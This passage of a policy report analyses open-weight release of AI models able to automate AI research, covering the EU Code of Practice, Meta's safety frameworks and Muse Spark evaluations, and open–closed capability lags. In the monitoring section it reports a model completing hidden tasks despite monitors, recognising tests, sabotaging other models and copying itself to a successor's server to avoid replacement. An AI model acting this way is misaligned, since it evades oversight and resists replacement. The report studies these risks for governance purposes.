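Fixed baselines go out of date. If models scoring 170 were already public, a rule based on the old baseline would block a model that scored 157, though releasing it would add very little. Developers could avoid this by blocking only releases that exceed both the ceiling and the current open frontier. If everyone followed this rule, small steps could never take the open frontier past the ceiling. But if one developer broke it, all the others could then release models as capable as the one that developer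 released.

A ceiling also requires somebody to decide how much risk is tolerable. The *International AI Safety Report* says companies or regulators must decide this before they can use marginal risk safely. The decision is especially hard for AI research because nobody knows which benchmark score corresponds to a dangerous speed-up in a recipient's research.

A cumulative budget would give society time to adapt, but without a ceiling it would only delay the outcome. At 5 points a year, the open frontier would still reach 165 after three years. The closest existing proposal, *CENTRY* (2026), defines risk as expected harm over a stated period and sets a budget for each component of a single AI system, so it does not cover a series of releases by different developers. A shared budget would need an authority that developers in several countries accept, and it would encourage developers to publish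 quickly before rivals used it up.

Tse and colleagues recommend a looser version, in which developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. They do not specify how often, or how much change would be too much. They also recommend the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for those well below, which makes the problem worse. If closed models improve by 15 points a year, an open developer that stays 15 points behind could qualify for lighter checks every year, even though each year's model is 15 points more capable than the last. Their red lines, which include loss of control, would still apply, but lighter checks are less likely to reveal that a model has crossed one.

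For AI research, the most sensible approach is probably to set a ceiling on absolute ability and also compare models below it with the open frontier. OpenAI did roughly this for biology with gpt-oss. The small-steps objection is much weaker when a developer can't use the comparison to justify releasing a model above the ceiling.

### Comparison with existing models in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes two rules that compare a new model with existing ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, requires developers who sign it to protect unreleased weights from attackers at least as capable as a group of about ten professional hackers with several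 months and up to €1 million.

A model is exempt from this requirement if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights the public can download. The logic is that a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than one they could download for free. The exemption covers only security, so the developer must still assess the model's risks and decide whether they are acceptable.

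The Code does not explain how to compare two models when each is better at some tasks. Suppose a closed model is worse than the best open model at most tasks but better at AI research. Exempting the closed model would leave the more dangerous ability unprotected. The Code says developers should interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks, so the better reading is that the exemption does not apply.

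A research-capable model that is ahead of every open model clearly needs protection, but only until its developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. Once the weights are public, other developers can stop applying the Code's security measures to any less capable model. Each release that raises the open frontier, even slightly, therefore extends this exemption to more capable models.

The Code does not permit a release merely because similar weights are already public. For each major risk, the developer must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. The developer chooses these limits, but they are absolute. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, and it requires every signatory to assess loss of control, including the danger that a model autonomously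 creates or improves other models. It suggests withholding the weights at first as one safeguard.

The other comparison rule relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either predate the Code or have passed a full risk assessment, and the new model's developer must know enough about it to assess it. Access to the weights might not be enough if the original developer keeps other important details private. The new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general ability and of the relevant risk, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. If the new model qualifies, its developer does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk.

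A model that qualifies under this rule must still complete the full risk assessment, but nothing in the definition seems to prevent it from then becoming the reference for the next model. This could let a developer make many small improvements in succession without an outside evaluation. The absolute levels should eventually stop this, but only if the developer has set them sensibly and its own tests detect when a model reaches them.

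## Meta's frameworks and its moves between open and closed release

Meta treated open release as normal practice in early 2025. It kept its best new model closed in April 2026, then returned to open release that August. Its 2025 safety rules mentioned automated AI research once, in passing. Meta now treats such research as a possible route to catastrophe, but one that depends little on whether a model's weights are public.

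### The framework of February 2025

Meta (2025) published its first safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, on 3 February. It covered catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. For each outcome, Meta described threat scenarios, which are the steps someone could take to cause it with a model's help. In one, a small group with little skill learns to do complex laboratory work. The more a model would help someone carry out a scenario, the higher Meta rated the model's risk.

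Version 1.1 of the framework had no threshold for AI research. It mentioned automated research only in a passage on testing, where Meta said it took account of abilities that could help people improve a model further. For example, if a model were mediocre at breaking into networks but good at training other models, recipients might use it to train one that is better at hacking, so testing only the original model would understate the danger. Research ability mattered only as a step towards hacking or weapons, and a model that could do all of a laboratory's research would not have received a higher rating for that alone.

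Meta reserved its top rating, critical, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this definition would keep a new model below critical if an equally capable rival existed, a weakness it shared with other comparisons with existing models. The next rating, high, applied to any model that gave significant help with a scenario, whether or not other models could do the same. Meta would not release such a model until safeguards had reduced the risk.

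Meta said at the time that it intended to keep releasing models openly. It argued that outsiders could then examine the models and help improve the science of testing them.

### Muse Spark and the turn to closed release

In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves and would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He gave no measurements, and Meta's framework set no level of self-improvement that would require the company to restrict open release.

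In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark as the model behind its assistant, Meta AI, and did not publish the weights. Meta's own rules would have made an open release difficult. According to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Spark without safeguards probably reached the high rating for chemical and biological risks. Meta reduced the risk with refusals, systems that detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users. Anyone with the weights could have run Spark without the detection and monitoring, and could probably have removed the refusals by retraining it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

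Meta now assesses a model's ability to do AI research under loss of control. It rated Spark "moderate or lower" in that category, so this ability was not the obstacle to an open release.

### The framework of April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the 2025 text. It has almost the same ratings, but Meta changed the action attached to each.

| Rating | Action in 2025 | Action in 2026 |
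|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (now "moderate or lower") | Release | Deploy |

The old rules already let Meta proceed once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, so the change is smaller than the much more permissive wording of the new labels suggests. The main difference is that Meta no longer halts by default.

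Other changes make the rules stricter. The main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it. In 2025, Meta covered an outcome only if people could not already bring it about with existing tools, which might include public models. Meta now asks whether people could bring it about without general-purpose AI, so a danger no longer drops out of the framework because earlier models already help with it.

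Meta removed the sentence about its intention to keep releasing models openly. It still lists open release as one way to deploy a model and says that sharing weights benefits transparency.

### How AI research could lead to a loss of control

The new framework adds loss of control as a third area of risk. Meta defines this as people losing the ability to steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems powerful enough to affect the world significantly, with no practical way to regain it. This could happen in too many ways to list, so Meta looked for controls that would have to fail for many of them to occur. It chose testing a model before deployment and monitoring it during use.

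Automated AI research threatens the first of these controls. In Meta's scenario, AI development speeds up until new abilities and behaviours appear faster than the organization can evaluate them. Suppose a team needs eight weeks to test a model, and a new model is ready every 24 weeks. If automated research cuts that interval to six weeks, the team will receive nearly nine models a year but can test only six or seven. Meta would then have to hire more testers, hold models back, shorten the tests or use models it had not finished testing. AI might also speed up the testing, as Meta acknowledges in its report on Spark.

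Meta assesses this danger in two stages. In the first, a checkpoint, it determines whether a model can autonomously and consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two or more hours. If the model fails this and the other loss-of-control checkpoints, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and requires no specific safeguards against loss of control.

A model that passes a checkpoint goes on to a harder test. For AI research, it can meet this test in either of two ways:

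- it autonomously completes research tasks typical of a senior research engineer who improves AI capabilities at Meta;
- it causes AI progress to accelerate substantially from historical rates.

Meta then carries out further threat modelling and prepares safety cases to decide whether the rating should be high or critical.

The first way is more useful for release decisions than Google's and Anthropic's measures of acceleration. Meta can give the model a set of research tasks the day training ends, without waiting to see whether its own progress speeds up. A recipient would also learn something about the model from the result, though they might lack the chips and code that Meta's engineers have.

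### Measuring acceleration by benchmark saturation

In a footnote, Meta explains what it would count as a substantial acceleration. A model must saturate benchmarks, meaning score close to the maximum, in several areas such as mathematics, scientific knowledge and agentic tasks. In each area, it must saturate at least two of the latest benchmarks released within an 18-month period, each within six months of its publication.

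Outsiders could check much of this from public scores and dates, which is an advantage over Google's undefined "substantially". But the result depends heavily on how difficult the benchmarks are. Suppose new benchmarks used to take two years to saturate. If the pace of progress doubles, they take one year, which doesn't count as an acceleration under Meta's rule. The pace would have to quadruple to bring that down to six months. Conversely, an easy benchmark might take only five months at the ordinary pace, and two of these in each area would satisfy the rule even if progress hadn't sped up.

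The doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic could therefore meet Anthropic's definition but fall short of Meta's. Meta's definition also doesn't distinguish progress due to automated research from progress due to buying more chips, whereas Anthropic's excludes the latter. Meta calls its definition a reasonable measure "at this stage". It is better suited to confirming a large acceleration than to giving early warning of one.

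### Extra testing for open weights

Meta designs its tests around how it plans to deploy a model. For a closed model, it considers attackers who send requests through an API and try to trick the model into answering. For an open-weight model, it also considers attackers who can retrain it.

Meta promises that before releasing a model openly, it will train the model further in each relevant domain to estimate its maximum capabilities. It may also remove the model's refusals. For tasks that require an agent, Meta promises to provide suitable software and a generous token budget, and to review the agent's records for easily fixed failures.

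This is stricter on paper than what OpenAI did for gpt-oss, because OpenAI left self-improvement out of its retraining and Meta makes no such exception. But Meta repeats the requirement for open weights only in its detailed rules for cybersecurity, not in those for loss of control, and it sets no minimum budget. A brief training run could meet the requirement while revealing little about what a state with large data centres could achieve.

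The safeguards Meta plans for loss of control would also do little to make a published model safer, because Meta can apply them only to models it runs. They include better detection of dangerous behaviour, research on keeping models easy to monitor, and ways of tracking how much automated research speeds up progress. If a model reached the high rating because of its research ability, Meta would need safeguards that still worked after someone retrained it, and Meta proposes none.

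### Is the risk similar for every kind of deployment?

Meta says that catastrophes in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology are more likely to come from hostile users of hosted or open-weight models. It says loss of control may occur with "similar probability with any type of deployment", including use inside the company. If this is right, keeping the weights private does much less to prevent loss of control than to prevent a biological attack.

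The claim is most convincing for the scenario in which development moves faster than testing. Meta could cause that on its own by using an unreleased model to build the next one. It has more computing power than nearly any recipient and would have the model first, so withholding the weights would not help. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their guidance on open releases for a related reason.

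But a release creates many deployments, so the overall probability of losing control is higher even if the probability for each deployment is similar. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of losing control of a model in a year. If 200 recipients each had the same chance, independently of one another, the probability of at least one losing control would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Most recipients would use the model much less intensively than the developer, but even if each had only a 0.01% chance, the release would raise the total risk from 1% to about 3%.

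Release also makes recovery harder. Meta can shut down every copy of a model that it hosts, provided the model has not escaped, but once the weights are public, each operator can shut down only its own copies. Meta's list of threats that need more research includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's computers, which would make the model harder to modify or shut down. Publishing the weights puts copies outside those computers from the start, though human operators would still control most of them.

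Meta's practice is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Two months after the framework, Meta released Muse Spark Contemplating, a version of Spark that coordinates several agents and reasons for longer. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) ruled out the AI acceleration scenario because users could reach the model only through a chat interface. Meta did not test retraining by attackers because users had no access to the underlying model. These are reasonable arguments about what customers can do, but they don't show what Meta's own staff could do with the model and a full set of tools. They also imply that the type of deployment matters a good deal, and that Meta would need different evidence before an open release.

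The biggest gap is deliberate use of AI research ability by people who remain in control. A hostile state might use downloaded weights to train a better hacking model, test it carefully and monitor everything it does. This would not fit Meta's loss-of-control scenarios because people would still control the model. A passage in the 2025 framework about automated research increasing a model's other abilities came closer to covering this danger, but Meta left it out of the 2026 text and did not list the omission among the key changes.

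As Meta says, withholding weights is less decisive against loss of control than against weapons, because the developer can cause loss of control alone. But release is still a significant consideration, and Meta's argument doesn't cover recipients who use the model exactly as they intend.

### The results for Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1

In July 2026, Meta updated Spark to version 1.1 and let outside developers use it through an API. The table compares the two versions' results, taken from the April report and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta considers the reference levels when it decides on a rating, but they don't determine it.

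| Test | Spark | Spark 1.1 | Reference level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Hard: fix bugs that take a professional over an hour | 42.9% | 57.1% (24 of 42 tasks) | About 50% |
| MLE-Bench: win a medal in one of 30 machine learning competitions | 15.8% | Not part of the assessment of AI acceleration | 60% |
| AIRS-Bench: average score on 20 research tasks | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.0 matches the best published human results |
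| AIRS-Bench: tasks on which the model beat those results | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | None given |
| SHADE-Arena: complete an assigned task and a hidden one despite a monitor | 8.8% | 6.8% | 60% |
| Agentic Misalignment: take harmful actions under pressure | 47.7% | 1.1% | At most 50% |
| MASK: stay honest under pressure | 89.1% | 95.7% | At least 40% |

Meta rated both versions of Spark "moderate or lower" for loss of control. The evidence on AI research was fairly clear for the first version, which fell short of both numerical thresholds for engineering. Version 1.1 passed one of them, which prompted further tests.

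Meta's software test was easier than the checkpoint in its framework. It used tasks of more than one hour, whereas the checkpoint specifies two hours, and it counted a task as solved if version 1.1 solved it at least once, although the framework requires consistent success. A model that fails at the shorter tasks would presumably fail at the longer ones, so the test is a cautious way to rule the ability out, but it can't establish that a model has reached the checkpoint. Version 1.1's pass was therefore a reason to look further, as Meta says, rather than proof of a dangerous ability.

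The further tests included newer coding benchmarks and long tasks in programming and web research. Version 1.1 trailed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or both on the coding tests, and matched or trailed the best rival models on the long tasks. Meta concluded that the model could not reliably run key parts of AI research over a sustained period.

That conclusion may well be right, but trailing a rival doesn't show how close a model is to a senior research engineer's ability. The framework calls for tasks typical of such an engineer at Meta, but the benchmarks Meta used come from other settings. Meta's assessment also doesn't apply the rule on benchmark saturation.

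### How much AIRS-Bench and MLE-Bench reveal

AIRS-Bench is the most relevant of these tests because it covers more of the research process. Its 20 tasks come from recent machine learning papers in areas such as language, mathematics and molecular modelling. The model receives no starting code and has to think of an approach, run experiments and refine its solution. In Meta's April tests, it had 24 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip to do this. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst solution that works, and 1 to the best published human result.

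Version 1.1 beat the human result on seven tasks, but Meta considers this too inconsistent to suggest that the model could automate research. For comparison, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.84. Meta's point makes sense for a model running a whole research programme unsupervised, where a failure at one stage can ruin the next.

Consistency matters less to a recipient who can check the results. The first version of Spark beat the human result on five tasks, but on two of them it did so in fewer than half of its ten attempts. As with gpt-oss, the recipient could run the model repeatedly and keep the best solution. They could also use it only for the kinds of problem it handles well and give the rest to people.

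The MLE-Bench result probably understates what Spark could do. Meta gave each attempt up to 24 hours, but Spark submitted its answer after an average of just under four. Meta took this as a sign of limited independence. Someone with the weights could write software that keeps the model working, or train it to use the full time. It would be natural for Meta to try both before an open release, since it tells testers in its framework to look for failures that are easy to fix.

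GPT-5.4 won medals in 18.6% of the competitions in Meta's tests but 23.3% in OpenAI's, and Meta thinks different agent software explains the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0%, but Meta found signs that it had memorized winning solutions to some competitions. Even if a different agent program raised Spark's score to 23.3%, it would still be far below 60%.

### Monitoring and awareness of being tested

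The two SHADE-Arena results are not directly comparable because the monitors had access to different information. The first version of Spark succeeded 8.8% of the time when the monitor had access only to its actions and answers, and less than 2% of the time when the monitor also had access to its reasoning. Version 1.1 succeeded 6.8% of the time against a monitor with access to its reasoning. Spark therefore seems to have become better at completing a hidden task under this closer monitoring, even though the main figure for version 1.1 is slightly lower.

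The low success rates depend on the monitor. Without one, the first version of Spark completed both tasks 36.2% of the time, and some recipients might run it that way.

Another problem is that Spark often recognises tests. Apollo Research, an outside organization that evaluates models, told Meta that Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. A model that can tell it is being tested might hide an ability. Meta checked for this on chemistry and biology questions and found too little evidence to worry about the results. It did not run the same check on the AI research tests, where a deliberate failure would make a model look safer to release.

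Version 1.1's reasoning mentioned how to respond to the test more often than the first version's did. Under the strongest pressure, when Meta told the model that its performance would affect whether it continued to exist, the rate was 30.1%, up from 15.2%. Its scores hardly changed. On Agentic Misalignment, however, harmful actions fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. Version 1.1 voiced awareness of the test in about 79% of cases, so the fall could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of the test, or both.

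Apollo Research also tested how Spark behaved when it worked on other models. With explicit instructions and no monitoring, Spark completed several short tasks that involved sabotaging another model by fine-tuning it. In a separate experiment, the testers strongly prompted Spark to pursue a goal and let it discover that a successor would replace it. Spark often copied itself to the successor's server and took its place. Meta notes that these situations were simple and artificial, which limits what they reveal about real use. The results are still a reason to check carefully any training work that such a model does, and after an open release every recipient would have to do this itself.

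### The return to open release in August 2026

Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights in August 2026. Zuckerberg defended open models in an essay that month, partly with an argument about the balance of power. Meta inferred Glimmer's rating for loss of control from Spark's instead of measuring that risk separately.

The inference is sensible for the model as released, provided that Glimmer is no better than Spark at any important part of AI research. Glimmer is a distilled model, and distilled models are usually weaker than the models they are trained to imitate. If Spark couldn't automate research, a weaker model almost certainly couldn't either.

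A rating inferred from Spark is a less reliable guide to what recipients could turn Glimmer into. Meta measured Spark for a closed deployment, in which customers could not retrain it. A ten-point gain, like the one Ahmad and colleagues' student model made, would have taken the first version of Spark from 42.9% to about 53% on the hard tasks, past Meta's reference level. Glimmer might start lower, the gain might be smaller on harder tasks, and crossing that level would only call for more tests. But the example shows why a rating inferred from a closed model can't replace the additional training Meta promises before an open release.

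Some of Meta's rules may also not apply to a smaller model. Meta applies the framework to "frontier" models, which it defines by their expected ability in the dangerous areas or by training that used at least 10²⁶ calculations. A model can qualify, for example, by being at least as advanced as one that Meta has found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards. Spark met that description in biology, so any later model as capable as Spark should qualify. A somewhat weaker distilled model might not, even if people could retrain it to Spark's level.

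### What the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would require

Meta also promised in August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Their release would be a more serious test of the framework than Glimmer, because the model belongs to a line that Meta had kept closed.

Meta says it would update its published assessment if a model moved from closed deployment to open release. The existing assessment of version 1.1 would be a poor substitute for that update because it centres on the API, which Meta called a conservative upper bound for the risk across its own products. That is reasonable for hosted products, but people with the weights could do things that no API customer can.

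Biology and hacking are likely to be harder obstacles than AI research. Without safeguards, version 1.1 was still rated high for chemical and biological risks, and Meta could not rule out the same rating for cybersecurity. Its safeguards again relied on refusals and on monitoring how people use the model. In biology, Meta gives an example of results it would accept: the model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of a set of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when under attack. If Spark 1.2 lost its refusals as easily as gpt-oss did, it would fail that test once attackers could retrain it. Meta would then need other evidence, for instance that it had kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data and that recipients couldn't easily restore it.

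For AI research, Meta could start with its existing tests. It could retrain version 1.2 on a large collection of research and programming tasks, have it use the full 24 hours on MLE-Bench, and count its best result from many attempts on AIRS-Bench. It could also check for deliberate underperformance on those tasks. Finally, Meta could give the retrained model the work its senior research engineers do. The framework requires this comparison, and an outside developer would most want to know its result.

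## Does release stop mattering once the capability has spread?

Meta would have much less reason to run such tests if it believed that its release made no difference. Open models catch up with closed ones within months, so a developer might think that withholding its weights achieves little because somebody else will soon publish an equally capable model. This reasoning is fairly good for a developer whose open rivals are level with it, but much weaker for one that is ahead of them, as the developer of the first model able to automate AI research probably will be.

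### The argument and its supporters

The full argument has four premises:

1. Open-weight models match closed ones within months.
2. If one developer withholds a model, another will publish a comparable one.
3. One developer's restraint therefore buys only a short delay.
4. The delay is worth less than the benefits people lose by waiting.

People can accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander estimates that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, and he expects this to continue. But he thinks those months are valuable, because well-behaved closed models could use them to warn people and help them prepare.

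According to Freedom Bunker's *Listen* (2026), Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, thinks Chinese developers have distilled the leading closed models and that their open models are now "just as competitive". He nevertheless wants to outlaw the open release of models above a certain level of dangerous biological ability.

The fourth premise has support from industry. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

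### How far open models are behind

No one has published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in AI research itself. The main estimates for general ability come from Epoch AI and from yaroslavvb (2026), whose *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's newer *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the lag in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings, also includes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

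| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models on furniture assembly | About 7 months |
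| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a hacking version of the Epoch index | 6–7 months |

For each day in the period it studied, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The four-month lag is the average time since that date. The test favors open models because Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead at least 5% of the time. If the open model must actually have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months.

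Kimi K2.6 shows why the choice of test matters. Released in April 2026, it scored 151.6, more than GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but less than Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). It had not yet caught up with the five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro on the stricter test, though on the looser one it could count as level with that model or even a later one.

The difference in scores also suggests a longer lag than four months. Open models were on average 8 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Frontier scores have recently risen by about 15 points a year, so an 8-point gap represents more than six months of progress.

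The UK AI Security Institute's range comes from two kinds of test. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, most of which called for one particular skill, and found GLM-5.2 about four months behind. On simulated attacks with many steps, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind, though the institute treats this as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. Open models from most of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed on these tests.

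### Why the lag in research ability may be longer

Epoch says its four-month estimate of how far open models lag may be too low, partly because open developers may train more aggressively for public benchmarks than closed developers do. The forum post *how far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch's estimate would give a lag of nearly eight months.

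Memorized material can also inflate scores. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that GLM-5.3 had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorization affects absolute scores more clearly than the gap between open and closed models. But a model that relies on memorized solutions would do worse on new research questions, which have none.

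Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host that runs an open model badly lowers its score. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their abilities.

GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short hacking exercises. AISI could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. Trouble with long plans would also hold it back in AI research, which consists largely of long tasks. AISI warns against inferring other abilities from its hacking results, so the lag in research could be four months or more than a year.

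### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose the time horizon of the best models doubles every *d* months and open models are *L* months behind. The open models then have a horizon of

2^(−*L*/*d*)

times that of the closed ones. With a lag of four months, this is half if horizons double every four months and a quarter if they double every two.

| Lag | Share of the closed horizon, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
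|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 35% |
| 4 months | 50% | 25% |
| 7 months | 30% | 9% |
| 12 months | 13% | 2% |

Even if the doubling time does not change, the gap in hours grows. If closed models can complete 16-hour tasks and open ones 8-hour tasks, one more doubling brings them to 32 and 16 hours. The lag is still four months, but the gap has grown from 8 hours to 16. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a measured example. GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind on hacking, where time horizons were doubling every 5.7 months, so its horizon was about half that of the leading models.

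The lag would grow if only the closed developers sped up. Suppose open developers start four months behind and keep to the normal pace while the frontier moves twice as fast. After a year, the frontier has made 24 months of normal progress and the open developers have made 12. The open developers have reached the level the frontier passed eight months earlier, so the lag has doubled, and they have 16 months of normal progress to make up. In practice they would probably do better than this, since they can distil the newer closed models and copy published methods.

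A wider capability gap between open and leading models makes it less likely that someone will use an open model to overtake the leaders. It also makes releasing a leading model more consequential, because recipients would gain the whole difference at once. A short lag is therefore a poor reason for a leading developer to think its own release would change little.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

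All these estimates use models that outsiders can test, but leading companies don't always release their best ones. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relays Axios reporting, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are still looking for ways to control unreleased models. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which also reprints Axios, adds that many employees think the most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

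These reports describe how worried the staff are but don't measure how far ahead the models are. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up is better evidence, but METR did not compare the company's unreleased models with open ones.

Withholding closed models can make open ones appear to catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Suppose the best released closed model scores 160, the best internal one 170 and the best open one 152. If closed releases stopped for six months while open and internal models kept improving by 15 points a year, the best open model would reach about 160 and the measured lag would almost vanish. The best internal model would reach about 178, still 18 points ahead.

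One proposal would limit this hidden gap. Amodei wants a waiting period before a new model may help develop its successor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start that period only once the public can use the model (AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). Patel reasons that using a model for recursive self-improvement is riskier than offering it to customers, so a company unwilling to risk offering it to customers should not use it for self-improvement either. This would give outsiders a better idea of where the frontier is, but it would also give open developers a stronger model to distil from sooner.

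### Who else would publish?

The second premise is most convincing for developers that already compete with open releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days apart in April 2026, and Epoch scored them at 149.9 and 151.6. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K2.6, people could still have downloaded GLM-5.1, which was about six weeks of frontier progress behind.

A company such as Anthropic is in a different position. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If Anthropic kept a new model closed, the public would get open weights of the same quality only when a close American rival published them or Chinese developers caught up. The American rival might never publish, and Chinese developers would probably need at least six months to catch up.

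Suppose each developer able to publish takes 24 months on average to do so, is equally likely to act in any month, and decides independently of the others. With *n* such developers, the first release comes after an average of 24/*n* months, so doubling the number of developers halves the average wait.

| Developers able to publish | First release | First release if one never publishes | Delay gained |
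|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 8 | 3 months | 3.4 months | About two weeks |

The argument therefore depends on who could build the model being released. Many developers can publish a good coding assistant, but perhaps only a few could publish the first model that does a research engineer's whole job.

Developers also influence one another. If one of the eight held back and its example made the other seven take twice as long, the first release would come after about 6.9 months. That is a delay of nearly four months, compared with two weeks if the other seven kept their pace. Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for safety work, apparently a first for a Chinese developer, suggests that norms can change. But Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that no shared standards guide such decisions.

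A developer that holds back cannot count on others to follow its example, because the evidence from the closed companies is mixed. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours with Amodei's September call for oversight, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed its direction. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

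The set of leading open developers can also change quickly. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) observes that the most discussed open models now all come from China, whereas most used to be Meta's. This supports the second premise, since other developers took Meta's place. But they did so partly by learning from closed models and from one another's open models. If a leading developer published its best weights, the next open models would improve, and this would speed up the spread of capability that was supposed to make the release harmless.

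### What a few months are worth

Cybersecurity defenders have already used a head start. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, and Fasano and colleagues report that it helped those defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, anyone could use GLM-5.3, which was similarly good at building exploits.

A few months help defenders little if they use the time to find flaws but don't get the fixes to users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

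In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. Unlike a hospital, a ransomware group can change tactics in a week. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. According to CBS News, safeguards on closed Claude models had blocked some of the investigation because they misclassified it as an attack. Delaying an open-weight release can therefore hurt defenders who have no access to a suitable closed model.

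For AI research there is no comparable list of flaws to repair. The months would mainly give people time to study the model, improve their oversight of it and agree on limits. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now bars that model from work on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If rivals do not wait, a six-month lead covers two waits of 90 days or three of 60, and a twelve-month lead covers twice as many.

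Publishing the weights of a leading model would use up that lead immediately. Companies that observed the waiting period would have to wait while other developers used the model to build its successor. The fourth premise is therefore weakest when AI research is close to being automated and governments are negotiating a slowdown. When neither is true, the lost benefits deserve more weight.

### Are open models the immediate problem?

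In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (24 November 2026), danielms, a forum user who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that these models are not the main danger for now. danielms considers recursive self-improvement the biggest problem and stopping frontier AI development the solution. In danielms's view, current open models cannot start recursive self-improvement because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work for long enough, and developers behind the frontier also lack the compute. danielms adds that the leading companies' internal models are far ahead and that the gap is probably widening. The post concludes that stopping the danger does not require a ban on open weights, which might even be counterproductive.

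This is plausible as a description of late 2026. METR found no such takeover of research even at Anthropic, where AI was still mostly assisting people. The step about compute is the weakest because it leaves out states with spare data centres and large companies that have fallen behind.

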